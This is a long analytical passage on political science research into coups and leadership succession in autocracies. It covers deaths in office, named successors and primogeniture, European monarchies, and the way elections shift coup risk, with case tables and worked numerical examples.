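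Ben Ali used a procedure that the constitution allowed, and Bourguiba was in poor health. Whether this was a coup depends on whether the medical finding was genuine or a pretext for removing him. The doctors signed their declaration in the middle of the night without examining Bourguiba, which makes a pretext more likely.

Many ageing rulers keep enough support to stay in office until they die. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers how authoritarian leaders other than monarchs left power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and only 10% to coups. Half of the long-serving rulers who were at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands died in office. These figures are shares of exits, so they don't measure the risk of a coup in any given year.

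### Coups after a death in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) argue in *When Dictators Die* that a ruler's death, unlike most other changes of leadership, rarely creates an opening for political change. They studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They report in a summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, that coups occurred in the year of the leader's death in 6% of cases, or about five. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%.

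They compare the 6% with a figure of 32% for autocrats who left office in other ways. The comparison makes death in office look safer than it is, because the other ways of leaving include coups. If a general overthrows a president, the year of the president's exit contains a coup by definition.

The 6% is better compared with the rate in an ordinary year. Coup attempts occur in about 4% of country-years and successful coups in about 2%, though both rates are higher in autocracies. If the 6% covers only the calendar year of the death, an average of half a year remained for a coup, so the full-year rate would be about 12%. With only five cases, the true figure could easily be half or double that. Coups may therefore be somewhat more common after a ruler's death than at other times, though the great majority of deaths are not followed by one.

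Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain the calm after a ruler dies in office by the incentives of the officials around him. These officials chose to support him until his death. They all want to keep their positions and could all lose power in a public fight over the succession, so they have a strong reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect those positions.

Uzbekistan's government announced President Islam Karimov's death on 2 September 2016. Under the constitution, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate. Instead, insiders worked together to make the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, interim president, and nobody openly challenged him.

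Such agreement is harder when the ruler has weakened every institution that could arrange it. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, 22% of highly personal dictatorships, which had neither a strong party nor a strong military, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of dictatorships with stronger institutions. Recent protests or coups also made instability more likely.

Rulers who died in office are also unrepresentative. They had been in power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, and any serious plots against them had failed. Their deaths are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a less secure ruler died.

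Research on European monarchs avoids some of this problem by comparing the period just after a ruler's natural death with other periods in the same states. Opalo, in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, describes a study of 28 states over 800 years by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, which found that successions after natural deaths substantially increased the risk of civil war. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes a monarch's death as the start of a dangerous period that ended only when a new monarch was firmly on the throne. This research covers civil wars under monarchs rather than coups against modern dictators, but the same method would be a good way to find out whether modern rulers' deaths increase the risk of a coup.

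Assassinations seem to have larger political effects than natural deaths. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful and failed assassination attempts, because whether an attempt succeeds is often a matter of luck. On average, the assassination of an autocrat led to a lasting move towards democracy.

This can be consistent with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding because the two studies make different comparisons. Jones and Olken compare leaders who died with leaders who survived, whereas Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compare deaths with other exits, including revolts and coups. A death could easily bring more change than a ruler's survival and less than a revolution. Neither comparison shows how much a death raises the risk of a coup.

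### What happened after particular deaths

The cases below include struggles for power and quiet successions.

| Country | Death of the ruler | What followed | Time after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Joseph Stalin, 5 March 1953 | Colleagues arrested the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria | 16 weeks |
| China | Mao Zedong, 9 September 1976 | His successor had the "Gang of Four" arrested | 4 weeks |
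| Algeria | Houari Boumediene, 27 December 1978 | Chadli Bendjedid became president without a coup | 6 weeks |
| South Korea | Park Chung-hee, 26 October 1979 | General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army | 7 weeks |
| Guinea | Ahmed Sékou Touré, 26 March 1984 | The army seized power | 8 days |
| Guinea | Lansana Conté, 22 December 2008 | Junior officers seized power | Hours |
| Uzbekistan | Islam Karimov, 2 September 2016 | The prime minister took over without a coup | 6 days |
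| Chad | Idriss Déby, 20 April 2021 | A military council led by his son took over | Same day |

All of these rulers died of natural causes except Park, whose intelligence chief shot him, and Déby, who died of wounds after visiting troops fighting rebels.

In Guinea in 1984, the prime minister became interim president, but the ruling party had not yet chosen a permanent successor when the army seized power. In 2008, the constitution gave the presidency to the speaker of the National Assembly, but Captain Moussa Dadis Camara announced a coup before the speaker could take office. In both cases, the person with the legal claim commanded no troops, and soldiers took power before he could win their support.

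Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's warning signs fit the second coup better than the first. Conté's government faced mass protests in 2007, and his security forces fired on the crowds, killing at least 30 people. Those forces had used violence to keep him in power but did nothing to protect his legal successor. Touré, in contrast, had ruled through a powerful party that controlled much of public life. The party still collapsed eight days after his death, perhaps because its strength had depended on him.

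The arrests in the Soviet Union and China were not coups under Powell and Thyne's definition, because the targets did not hold the country's top executive office. Beria was one of several men who took over the government after Stalin died. The others feared his control of the police and had army officers arrest him at a leadership meeting. In China, Hua Guofeng was already premier when Mao died. He worked with army leaders and the head of the leadership's guard unit to arrest Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three of her allies.

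South Korea and Chad are harder to classify. Chun, who was investigating Park's murder, used the inquiry to arrest the army chief on 12 December. This gave him control of the army, but the civilian president, Choi Kyu-hah, remained in office until August 1980. In Chad, officers suspended the constitution and bypassed the speaker of parliament, who should have become interim president. Opposition politicians called this a coup, but a strict reading of the definition would exclude it because there was no sitting president to remove.

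Coup data may therefore miss some seizures of power that follow a leader's death. It makes sense to leave out Beria's arrest and the takeover in Chad when predicting whether a president will fall, but a study of when armed insiders are most likely to use force against one another should include them.

Algeria also had a powerful army, and Boumediene had himself come to power in a coup. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019), he died of a rare blood disease after 13 years in power. Senior officers settled on Bendjedid, one of their own, who stayed in office until 1992. Unlike Guinea's civilian heirs, Bendjedid had the army's support from the start.

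These cases cannot show how often deaths lead to coups, because many of them are famous for what followed. *The Politics of Succession in Black Africa* (Hughes and May, 1988) is less selective. It lists ten rulers in sub-Saharan Africa whose deaths between 1963 and 1986 were followed by orderly successions, including Jomo Kenyatta of Kenya in 1978 and Seretse Khama of Botswana in 1980. It identifies only two deaths that quickly led to a military takeover, those of Touré and of Somalia's president, Abdirashid Shermarke. A policeman assassinated Shermarke in October 1969, and the Somali army seized power six days later.

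That makes two rapid takeovers after 12 deaths, or 17%. The difference from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's 6% could be due to chance. The African figure also includes assassinations and accidents, and comes from a time and region with many coups. Hughes and May count 53 irregular or violent changes of leader in the region between 1965 and 1987 and 21 peaceful ones, so a ruler's death was probably not much more dangerous than many other moments.

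Four African leaders died in office in 2012. They are a small sample, but one not selected by whether a coup followed. In Ghana, the vice-president took over on the day John Atta Mills died. In Ethiopia, the deputy prime minister succeeded Meles Zenawi. In Malawi, some ministers tried to stop Vice-President Joyce Banda from succeeding Bingu wa Mutharika, but she took office within two days. Guinea-Bissau was the only one of the four countries to have a coup. President Malam Bacai Sanhá died in January, and in April soldiers arrested the interim president and the prime minister, who was leading in the election to replace Sanhá.

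Guinea-Bissau already had a long history of military intervention. The president's death left a vacancy, and soldiers staged a coup when the election to fill it was about to produce a president they distrusted. The immediate cause was probably the choice of successor rather than the death itself.

### Is illness more dangerous than death?

There are good reasons to expect more coups while a ruler is ill than after he dies. An illness can last for years, and nobody knows when it will end. Meanwhile, the ruler can still dismiss or arrest people he suspects, so insiders who fear him have a reason to act first. Those who expect to lose from the succession may also want to change its outcome before he dies. After his death, insiders no longer have to fear him, and they have to agree on a new leader quickly or risk losing power together.

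Data on deaths in office also omit ill leaders who were overthrown before they died. Suppose that, of 100 fatally ill rulers, 20 lose power in coups while ill and 80 die in office. Coups follow five of the 80 deaths, or about 6%. A researcher who looked only at the deaths would conclude that a ruler's final illness seldom leads to a coup, even though 25 of the 100 cases included one.

The available estimates do not settle the matter. In the 2022 model, illness adds about six percentage points to the yearly risk of a coup in countries with medium-sized coalitions, but the estimate is uncertain and does not hold for the smallest or largest coalitions. The 6% figure for the year of a ruler's death is the total risk rather than an increase in risk, and it covers only autocracies. A fair test would count coup attempts against the same set of rulers from the first signs of illness until death,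 and then in the year or two after they died.

Zimbabwe's army moved against Robert Mugabe before he died. In 2016, when Mugabe was 92, Good Authority identified the country as at higher risk of instability if he died in office. Protest movements had been challenging the government for months, although the ruling party was strong enough to organise a succession. In November 2017 the army put Mugabe under house arrest, and he resigned within a week. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute his fall to his declining health and the fear that his wife would succeed him. He lived for almost two more years.

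## Does a named successor prevent coups or invite them?

The army moved against Robert Mugabe shortly after he dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The generals sided with Mnangagwa, who became president. Mugabe had played possible successors off against each other for years, and he fell once he seemed to have chosen one. Leaving the choice open can also be dangerous, because insiders who expect a fight over the succession may start it early.

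### The ruler's dilemma

If a ruler has no designated successor, the people around him face what Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call a coordination problem. They can keep their positions after he dies only by agreeing on a replacement. If they doubt they will agree, each has to prepare for a struggle. One of them may attempt a coup while the ruler is still alive, because a successful plotter becomes the obvious person for the others to support.

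A designated successor gives insiders somebody to support without a coup. But he also gains allies and resources, and he takes power as soon as the ruler is gone. The political scientist John Herz called this risk to the ruler the crown-prince problem in 1952.

The successor has a reason to take power early, because the ruler may change his mind. Li, Yu and Zhang argue in *Designated Succession* that rulers appoint successors only when they can remove them. They recount that Mao Zedong turned against two of his successors, Liu Shaoqi and then Lin Biao, after each allegedly tried to take over too soon. A ruler may dismiss an heir he suspects, so an heir who expects this may attempt a coup first.

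Naming one person also disappoints everyone else who wanted the job. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, points out that a coup may then be their only route to power. Mexico's ruling party reduced this danger by keeping the choice secret. Each president picked his successor from the cabinet near the end of a single six-year term. Until then he made it appear that three or four ministers were in the running, so the losers had little time to organise. The system produced 11 peaceful transfers of power between 1934 and 2000.

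### When does naming a successor pay?

*The Prince* (Konrad and Mui 2015) models a king who can appoint a prince as his successor. The prince is a more dangerous rival than any other challenger, which Konrad and Mui call the elevated threat effect. But he also wants to protect the throne he expects to inherit, so other challengers have to defeat him as well as the king. They call this the barrier effect. The king benefits from having a prince if the barrier effect outweighs the elevated threat effect.

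The model follows the contest over an unlimited number of periods, but a one-period example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a king faces three dukes, each with a 40% chance of overthrowing him. Taking power is worth 100 to a duke and failure is worth −30, so an attempt is worth 22 on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30). The king must give each duke 22 to keep him loyal, or 66 in total.

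The king then makes one of the dukes his prince. Either of the other dukes would now have to defeat both the king and the prince, which cuts the chance of success to 20%. An attempt is worth −4 to them, so they stay loyal without payment. The prince's own chance of overthrowing the king rises to 60%, which makes an attempt worth 48 to him. If he values waiting for the throne at 35, the king needs to pay him only 13.

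If the prince puts no value on waiting, perhaps because he is older than the king, the king must pay 48 for his loyalty, which is still less than 66. But a king who started with only two dukes would pay just 44 without a prince, so he would be better off not naming one. In this example, naming a successor benefits the ruler when he has many rivals and the heir has good reason to be patient.

In an undergraduate thesis, *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, Lee (2026) criticises Konrad and Mui for assuming that the prince can never join forces with a duke. This objection is serious because a vice-president who plots with a general becomes an extra threat to the ruler instead of a barrier to coups. In Lee's own model, the people who were passed over may also strike before the successor has built up his power, and appointing a successor helps the ruler only in a narrow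 set of cases, where it persuades a dangerous rival to wait.

Lee calculates that autocracies had a formal successor only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023. That share is surprisingly low if naming a successor usually makes rulers safer. *The problem of succession* (Taylor 2001) argues that a self-interested ruler will not name a successor at all. However, Lee's figure leaves out informal heirs. Kim Jong-il of North Korea arranged for his son to succeed him but did not make the son's name public until the year before his own death.

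### Why an eldest son can afford to wait

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the ruler's eldest son inherits, mostly solves the dilemma. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait for his father to die.

Suppose an heir expects to live another $L$ years and the ruler another $D$ years. A coup has a chance $p$ of success, and an heir who fails will never rule. If he waits, he has a chance $q$ of still being the heir when the ruler dies. An heir who wants to rule for as many years as possible should wait if

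$$q(L-D) \geq pL$$

Suppose a king of 55 expects to live another 15 years, and a coup has a 50% chance of success. His son is 25 and expects to live another 40 years. If the son is certain to inherit, he would get 25 years on the throne by waiting and an average of 20 from a coup. The king's brother is 50 and expects to live another 20 years. If he were the heir instead, he would get 5 years by waiting and an average of 10 from a coup.

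The son's patience also depends on how secure his position is. If there is a 30% chance that the king will replace him, waiting is worth only 17.5 years, and the son should attempt the coup too. Primogeniture is useful partly because it makes the heir hard to replace. A general of the brother's age would be a worse choice of successor than either relative, because he commands troops, which raises $p$, and the king can dismiss him, which lowers $q$.

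*Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee 2007) gives examples of other relatives who did not wait for power. The Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo repeatedly sent his brother abroad after the brother plotted against him in the 1930s. Syria's Hafez al-Assad survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in 1979 despite being 18 years younger, since being younger makes a relative willing to wait only if he expects to inherit.

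### Evidence from European monarchies

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some states practised primogeniture. In others, the elite elected the king, usually from a royal family. The rest followed agnatic seniority, under which the king's next-oldest brother inherited the throne before any of the king's sons.

A monarch counts as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The last column of the table shows the share deposed divided by the average length of a reign, which gives a rough hazard rate.

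| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22 years | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15 years | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 10 years | 6.3 |

Part of this gap could come from differences between periods or states. After adjusting for trends over time, Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that the hazard of deposition was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. The estimate fell to 63% when they also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and how long the state had existed.

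Kokkonen and Sundell also conclude that the crown-prince problem is worse than the coordination problem, so a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of his own age. In comparisons between periods in the same state, the hazard of deposition was 2.6 times as high under agnatic seniority as under election. It was nearly 11 times as high under a narrower definition of deposition that leaves out most murders and deaths in civil wars. But only 124 monarchs ruled under agnatic seniority, and in the comparison across all states, the difference from election is not statistically significant under the main definition after adjusting for other influences. The evidence for primogeniture is much stronger than the evidence that having no heir is safer than having a brother as heir.

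It is harder to establish whether patient sons explain the result. Kings whose sons succeeded them were about a quarter as likely to be deposed as kings whose brothers did. This comparison is partly circular, because a brother who overthrows a king usually succeeds him. Kokkonen and Sundell recognise the problem, but could not identify every possible heir and compare ages directly.

Strong kings may also have found it easier to impose primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell looked at changes within states, 12 of which switched rules, and found that the hazard was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This accounts for permanent differences between states, but states may still have adopted primogeniture just as their kings were becoming stronger.

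Their method for dating new rules may add a small bias in the same direction. They count a new law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch survived his first year. If a king adopted primogeniture and his brother promptly overthrew him, they would count the king's fall under the old rule. This can affect only a few of the 451 reigns, but it matters more for the comparison within the 12 states.

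The later study of European civil wars that Opalo describes addresses part of this problem by looking at natural deaths, whose timing kings did not choose. It found that primogeniture reduced the risk of a war over the succession, and that such wars declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. However, the succession rule was still a choice, and the result concerns wars after a king's death rather than coups while he was alive.

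Even if primogeniture was much safer for kings, many states took centuries to adopt it, partly because it could put a child or an incompetent on the throne. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult kings who were readier for battle. Kokkonen and Sundell find that primogeniture at first increased the risk that foreign enemies would depose a monarch, and became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years.

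They find a similar pattern among 44 monarchs who came to power after 1900 in nine absolute monarchies. No monarch was deposed in the three countries with primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco), while each of the other six had at least one deposition. In Qatar, one of the six, the crown prince overthrew his father in 1995, so a named heir does not always wait to succeed. Nine countries are too few to separate the effect of primogeniture from other differences between them.

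### Evidence from modern dictatorships

Most modern dictators are not monarchs, and few pass power to their children. Brownlee studied 258 non-monarchs who had held power for at least three years since the Second World War, and found 22 cases where hereditary succession was possible. In seven of these, the ruler took power before the ruling party existed. Five of the seven groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases, the party existed before the ruler took power, and only three sons succeeded.

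Brownlee's finding fits Tullock's view that insiders accept a son when they have no tested way of choosing anyone else. But the study is about who took over, so it cannot show that having an heir protected the father from coups. It also leaves out rulers who fell within three years of taking power, the period when reshuffling coups are most common.

*Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) directly tests the effect of succession rules on coup attempts. It finds that dictators with institutionalised rules were less likely to face an attempt. Frantz and Stein argue that a succession rule makes plotting harder because it gives some insiders more to gain by waiting. As Lee explains their reasoning, someone invited to join a plot can report it and move up the line of succession, so plotters can trust fewer people.

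In *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), Anne Meng finds that 44% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful. In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), she argues that a succession rule has to make it safe for the old leader to leave and possible for the new one to take over. Using data on African autocracies, she finds that constitutional rules work best when they name the vice-president, whose access to money and officials deters rivals from challenging the succession, and are ineffective when they name somebody without a power base.

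Tanzania is her main example of success. Its constitution makes the vice-president next in line, presidents rarely change their vice-presidents, and the country has had four peaceful changes of leader since independence. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré's constitution set out no clear procedure for succession, and soldiers took over days after he died. Tanzania's presidents also shared power in other ways, including through a working cabinet, so the comparison cannot show how much the succession rule contributed.

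Meng's findings make the ruler's dilemma harder to resolve. A vice-president needs allies and resources to take over peacefully if the leader dies in office, but these would also help him stage a coup. Meng thinks this threat is useful because it forces the leader to keep his promises to other insiders, though the leader may not welcome it.

### Do safe leaders name successors?

All of these findings could be misleading if leaders name successors only once they are safe. Suppose 100 leaders face a 2% yearly risk of a coup and another 100 face a 10% risk. Of the safer leaders, 60 name a successor, compared with 20 of the others, and having a successor doesn't change anyone's risk. The average risk would still be 4% for leaders with successors and 7.3% for those without. A researcher might wrongly conclude that naming a successor nearly halves the risk.

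Sharman argues that a secure leader can use the position of named successor to reward an ally, because he controls the army and can stop the ally from turning on him. An insecure leader cannot take that risk. The post also benefits only one person, so it is a poor way to win over a large opposition.

Meng argues the opposite, that leaders who expect a violent end have the most reason to adopt succession rules, since a secure leader does not need them. This disagreement affects how we read the other studies. If Meng is right, leaders with successors started out in more danger than average, so simple comparisons understate how much successors protect them. The same comparisons overstate it if Sharman is right.

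To test his argument, Sharman first estimated the risk of a successful coup for 2,400 country-years in 103 autocracies between 1961 and 2006. He used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. The model used 23 variables, including the leader's age, national income and whether there was a ruling party. It scored 0.89 for accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

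He then found that countries were less likely to have a vice-president in years when their estimated coup risk was higher. A rise of ten percentage points in coup risk went with a fall of between 3.8 and 5.5 points in the chance of having a vice-president, depending on what else he adjusted for. This is a substantial effect, since countries had a vice-president in only 20% of the years he studied, but ten-point changes in risk are unusual. A rise of about five points, a more typical change within a country, went with a fall of two to three points.

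The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version, the 95% confidence interval for a ten-point rise runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a fall of about 7.8 points. Only 39 of the 102 countries in this test gained or lost a vice-president during the period, so the evidence for changes within countries comes from those 39.

Sharman uses El Salvador to illustrate the pattern. The country's estimated coup risk was about 20% in 1979, when officers seized power, 45% in 1980 and 11% in 1981. The new junta suspended the vice-presidency after the coup and did not fill it again until December 1980. The junta may have waited until it felt safe, or the officers may have discarded the old constitution and taken a year to replace it. If coups often eliminate the vice-presidency and also leave a country at higher risk of another coup, Sharman's correlation would appear even if no leader had weighed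 the danger of naming a successor.

One of his checks counts against this explanation. Coups often abolish legislatures and ruling parties too, yet his estimate grows slightly when he adjusts for whether the country has them and for its level of democracy. Excluding the first two years after every coup would be a better test.

Mugabe is a better example for Sharman's argument. Zimbabwe created its vice-presidency in 1987, when Mugabe had just absorbed the main opposition party and gained control of nearly all senior appointments. He added a second vice-president in 1990 and gave that post to former opposition leaders until 2013. He created these posts when he was at his strongest, and they helped him keep his power.

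Sharman's results are compatible with successors protecting leaders. He measures coup risk and the vice-presidency in the same year, so the correlation he finds could arise partly because vice-presidents make coups less likely. In *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance* (2024), he accepts that succession rules make coups less likely if the leader's position falls vacant.

But the difference in risk he finds is large enough to distort other studies. His figures imply that a country's estimated coup risk was about two percentage points lower in years when it had a vice-president, in a sample where the average risk was only 4%. A study that simply compared leaders with and without successors could therefore find a large benefit even if successors had no effect.

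Frantz and Stein answer Sharman most directly. One of their tests uses instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects whether a country has succession rules but has no other connection to coups. If countries that have rules because of this factor also have fewer coup attempts, the rules are probably responsible. Such a factor is hard to find, because whatever leads a dictator to accept an institution such as succession rules often also affects his relations with the army.

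Kokkonen and Sundell's comparison within states partly addresses the possibility that leaders who were already safer adopted succession rules, but Sharman also compares countries with themselves over time and still finds that safety and succession arrangements go together. Meng's African evidence is more open to this objection, since leaders who can trust their vice-presidents may have had peaceful handovers anyway. A stronger test would match leaders with similar estimated coup risks, some of whom then adopted a succession rule, and compare how many coup attempts each group faced afterwards.

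Succession arrangements probably give leaders some protection, at least when the heir is young and secure in his position. The size of the effect in modern dictatorships is unknown, but it is likely smaller than a simple comparison suggests.

### Rules, people and expectations

A succession rule and a named successor can have different effects, although many studies use one to measure the other. Under primogeniture, the rule picks the person, but a constitution that puts the vice-president next in line usually leaves the president free to choose and dismiss the vice-president. Zimbabwe's 2017 coup followed a change in who held the vice-presidency. The office existed throughout the crisis, so a dataset that records only whether a country has a vice-presidency would show no change in the month Mugabe fell.

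Leaders who can replace their successors at will can protect themselves by doing so. A president who replaces his vice-president every two years stops any one deputy from building a following, but he also gives each less reason to wait for power, because none can expect to inherit it. A fixed succession rule gives the heir more reason to wait but may leave the ruler with an heir he distrusts.

A rule on paper may also have little effect if insiders expect others to ignore it. When President Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo died in February 2005, the speaker of parliament was next in line under the constitution, but he was abroad and could not get back into the country, and Eyadéma's son Faure took over. Mexico's presidents, by contrast, chose their successors by an informal practice that the ruling party followed for more than 60 years. Politicians who lost out in one round could be fairly confident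 of another in six years.

The date of a law is therefore a poor measure of when a succession rule begins to work. Kokkonen and Sundell require that at least one succession has followed the rule, which introduces bias but is a sensible way to separate real rules from paper ones. A new rule has no such record, so it may do little to reassure insiders during the reign of the leader who adopts it.

A ruler can try to make the succession more credible by building support for his heir. Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that personalist dictators help create a group of supporters for the successor from outside their own inner circle. Once in power, the successor relies on this group while he pushes aside his predecessor's closest allies. A clear succession is supposed to reassure those allies, among others, but if they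 expect to be pushed aside, they have a reason to act against the heir, or against the ruler who chose him, while the old ruler is still alive.

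## Do elections, term limits and disputed transfers of power trigger coups?

Elections and term limits set a date for a change of leader, so insiders can plan around it, whereas an heir may wait decades without knowing when the ruler will go. Some insiders will want to remove the leader or stop a rival from taking over. Others, often including the leader, will want to prevent a handover in which they would lose their jobs or their protection from prosecution. The leader may attempt a self-coup to prevent it.

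### Why plotters act around elections

Officers in a dictatorship rarely know how many people would defend the leader, and an election gives them some evidence. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that he is popular. A popular leader would get less than 60% of the vote one time in ten, and an unpopular leader six times in ten. If he gets 55%, the chance that he is popular falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 14\%$$

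If every leader rigged the vote to give himself 95%, officers would learn nothing from the results, but the leader would lose the benefits of a convincing win. Higashijima argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* that dictators who misjudge this trade-off risk protests, coups or defeat at the polls.

An election also helps opponents act at the same time. Knutsen, Nygård and Wig (2017), in *Autocratic Elections*, point out that people who cannot safely communicate can still expect one another to act around a vote. Blatant fraud makes this easier because the whole country experiences it at once. Each person is also less likely to be punished in a large crowd. Officers who see the crowds may conclude that the public would welcome a coup.

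Wig and Rød (2016) argue in *Cues to Coup Plotters* that regime insiders often attempt coups after elections to prevent a revolution that would cost them their privileges. Insiders judge how likely a revolution is from the leader's vote share and the opposition's reaction. If the danger seems serious, they may remove the leader as a concession or take over to repress the opposition more harshly. Wig and Rød's statistical tests support this argument. Knutsen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the risk of a coup rises substantially after elections in which the opposition shows its strength.

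In Guatemala, the military government's chosen candidate won the presidential election of March 1982. Allegations of fraud led to protests and violence, and on 23 March officers overthrew the outgoing president, Romeo Lucas García, saying they wanted to restore order. The security services had expected the weeks after the vote to be dangerous. But Lucas García's choice of candidate may already have turned part of the army against him, in which case the election was an opportunity for the coup rather than its underlying cause.

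Electoral rules also affect what officers can learn from a result, according to *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (2019). Suppose three candidates get 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote, and everyone who voted for the other two likes the leading candidate least. He wins if the rules require only the most votes, but he would lose a runoff against either rival by 60% to 40%. The National Interest's *Myanmar's Coup and Its Recent Elections* reports research finding that a large share of the vote for the winner makes a coup less likely if he needs a majority, but not if he needs only the most votes.

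It applies this finding to Myanmar, where the National League for Democracy won the November 2020 election under first-past-the-post rules. The army seized power on 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet. Myanmar is a poor illustration, because the party had won more than 80% of the contested seats and the generals had little reason to doubt its popularity. They probably acted because they feared the winners would weaken the army's position, and the opening of parliament was their deadline.

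### How much do elections raise the risk?

Knutsen and colleagues studied 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. 10% of the years included an election for the country's leader, but 35% of the 199 regime breakdowns happened in those years. By these figures, about 18% of election years had a breakdown, compared with fewer than 4% of other years.

To separate the immediate effect of an election from its later effect, they use two variables that shrink at different speeds. One halves every year after the election and the other every eight years. In their simplest model, the effect on the log odds of breakdown $t$ years after an election is

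$$2.11 \times 2^{-t} - 0.93 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

The table compares the resulting odds with those of a similar regime without elections. The last column comes from a model that also adjusts for region and decade.

| Years since the election | Simplest model | Adjusted for region and decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 0.8 times |
| 2 | 0.8 times | 0.5 times |
| 3 | 0.6 times | 0.4 times |
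| 5 | 0.6 times | 0.4 times |

Dictatorships have held elections about every five years on average since the Second World War, according to a summary of the research, *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (2017). Averaged over a five-year cycle, elections raise the odds of breakdown by about 30% in the first model and lower them by about 10% in the second. The evidence that elections concentrate the danger in certain years is therefore much clearer than the evidence that they change the total danger.

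Some governments call elections when they feel secure, and others when they are already in trouble. Knutsen and colleagues tried to account for this by using the spread of elections in other countries to predict when a government would hold one. The increase in risk around elections held up in this test and many others, but the later fall in risk was less robust.

These results are about regime breakdown, not specifically coups. A ruling party that loses an election and leaves peacefully counts as a breakdown, as does a revolution. Most reshuffling coups do not count because they leave the same group in power, and the main analysis leaves out even the Guatemalan coup of 1982. In an election year, the risk of a coup could therefore rise by much less than the risk of breakdown, or by more.

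The effect of elections on coup risk may depend on the economy. Krishnarajan and Rørbæk (2020), in *The Two-sided Effect of Elections on Coup Attempts*, find that elections during an economic crisis raise the risk of a coup attempt, while elections during an expansion lower it. An average across all elections would hide both effects. The authors argue that a crisis brings out the government's opponents and leads the government to use more repression, whereas growth brings out its supporters.

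### Does accepted turnover make coups rarer?

A party accepts losing an election more easily if it expects a fair chance at the next one. Suppose a party has just lost, and each term in office is worth 100. A coup has a 30% chance of giving it power for three terms and a 70% chance of failing, which would leave it 60 worse off. An attempt is worth 48 on average (0.3 × 300 − 0.7 × 60). If the party has a 40% chance of winning each of the next two elections, waiting is worth 80. If it expects the new government to rig those elections and cut its chance to 10% in each, waiting is worth 20, less than the coup attempt.

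In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, irregular removal is very rare in the broadest democracies, where leaders regularly leave office after losing elections. This fits the argument, but these democracies also tend to be richer and have better control over their armies. Selection is also a problem, because a country can build a long record of peaceful handovers only if no coup interrupts it.

Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, find that nominally democratic institutions reduce reshuffling coups, which replace only the leader, but not coups that change the regime. Insiders who can protect their interests through a party or legislature have less reason to replace the leader, but these institutions do little to deter people who want to end the regime.

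None of this isolates the effect of turnover. A better test would follow countries through their first and second peaceful handovers to an opposition party and compare each country's coup attempts before and after, allowing for economic growth. Accepted turnover probably lowers the risk of a coup, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### When everyone expects the leader to leave

A president who is about to leave office can offer supporters little for the future. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a fatal illness creates this problem because the leader will not be there to reward them later. A term limit that everyone expects the president to obey has the same effect, except that everyone knows the date he will leave.

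Hale (2005), in *Interpreting the Color Revolutions and Prospects for Post-Soviet Democratization*, uses similar reasoning to explain the "colour revolutions" in Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005). He argues that they were part of a regular cycle in what he calls patronal presidentialism, a system in which a powerful president also controls a large network of personal favours and threats. Many observers saw them instead as democratic breakthroughs.

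As long as officials and business owners expect the president to stay, they compete to please him, and the country looks like an autocracy. Once they expect him to go, they have to guess who will next be able to reward and punish them. They split into rival groups, and for a while the country looks more democratic. A new president then rebuilds the network of officials and business owners.

According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of researchers on the former Soviet Union, a popular president can hold his allies together by endorsing a successor, who is then likely to win. An unpopular president cannot, so his allies have more reason to join the opposition. Every colour revolution happened when an unpopular president was already a lame duck, meaning that people expected him to leave soon.

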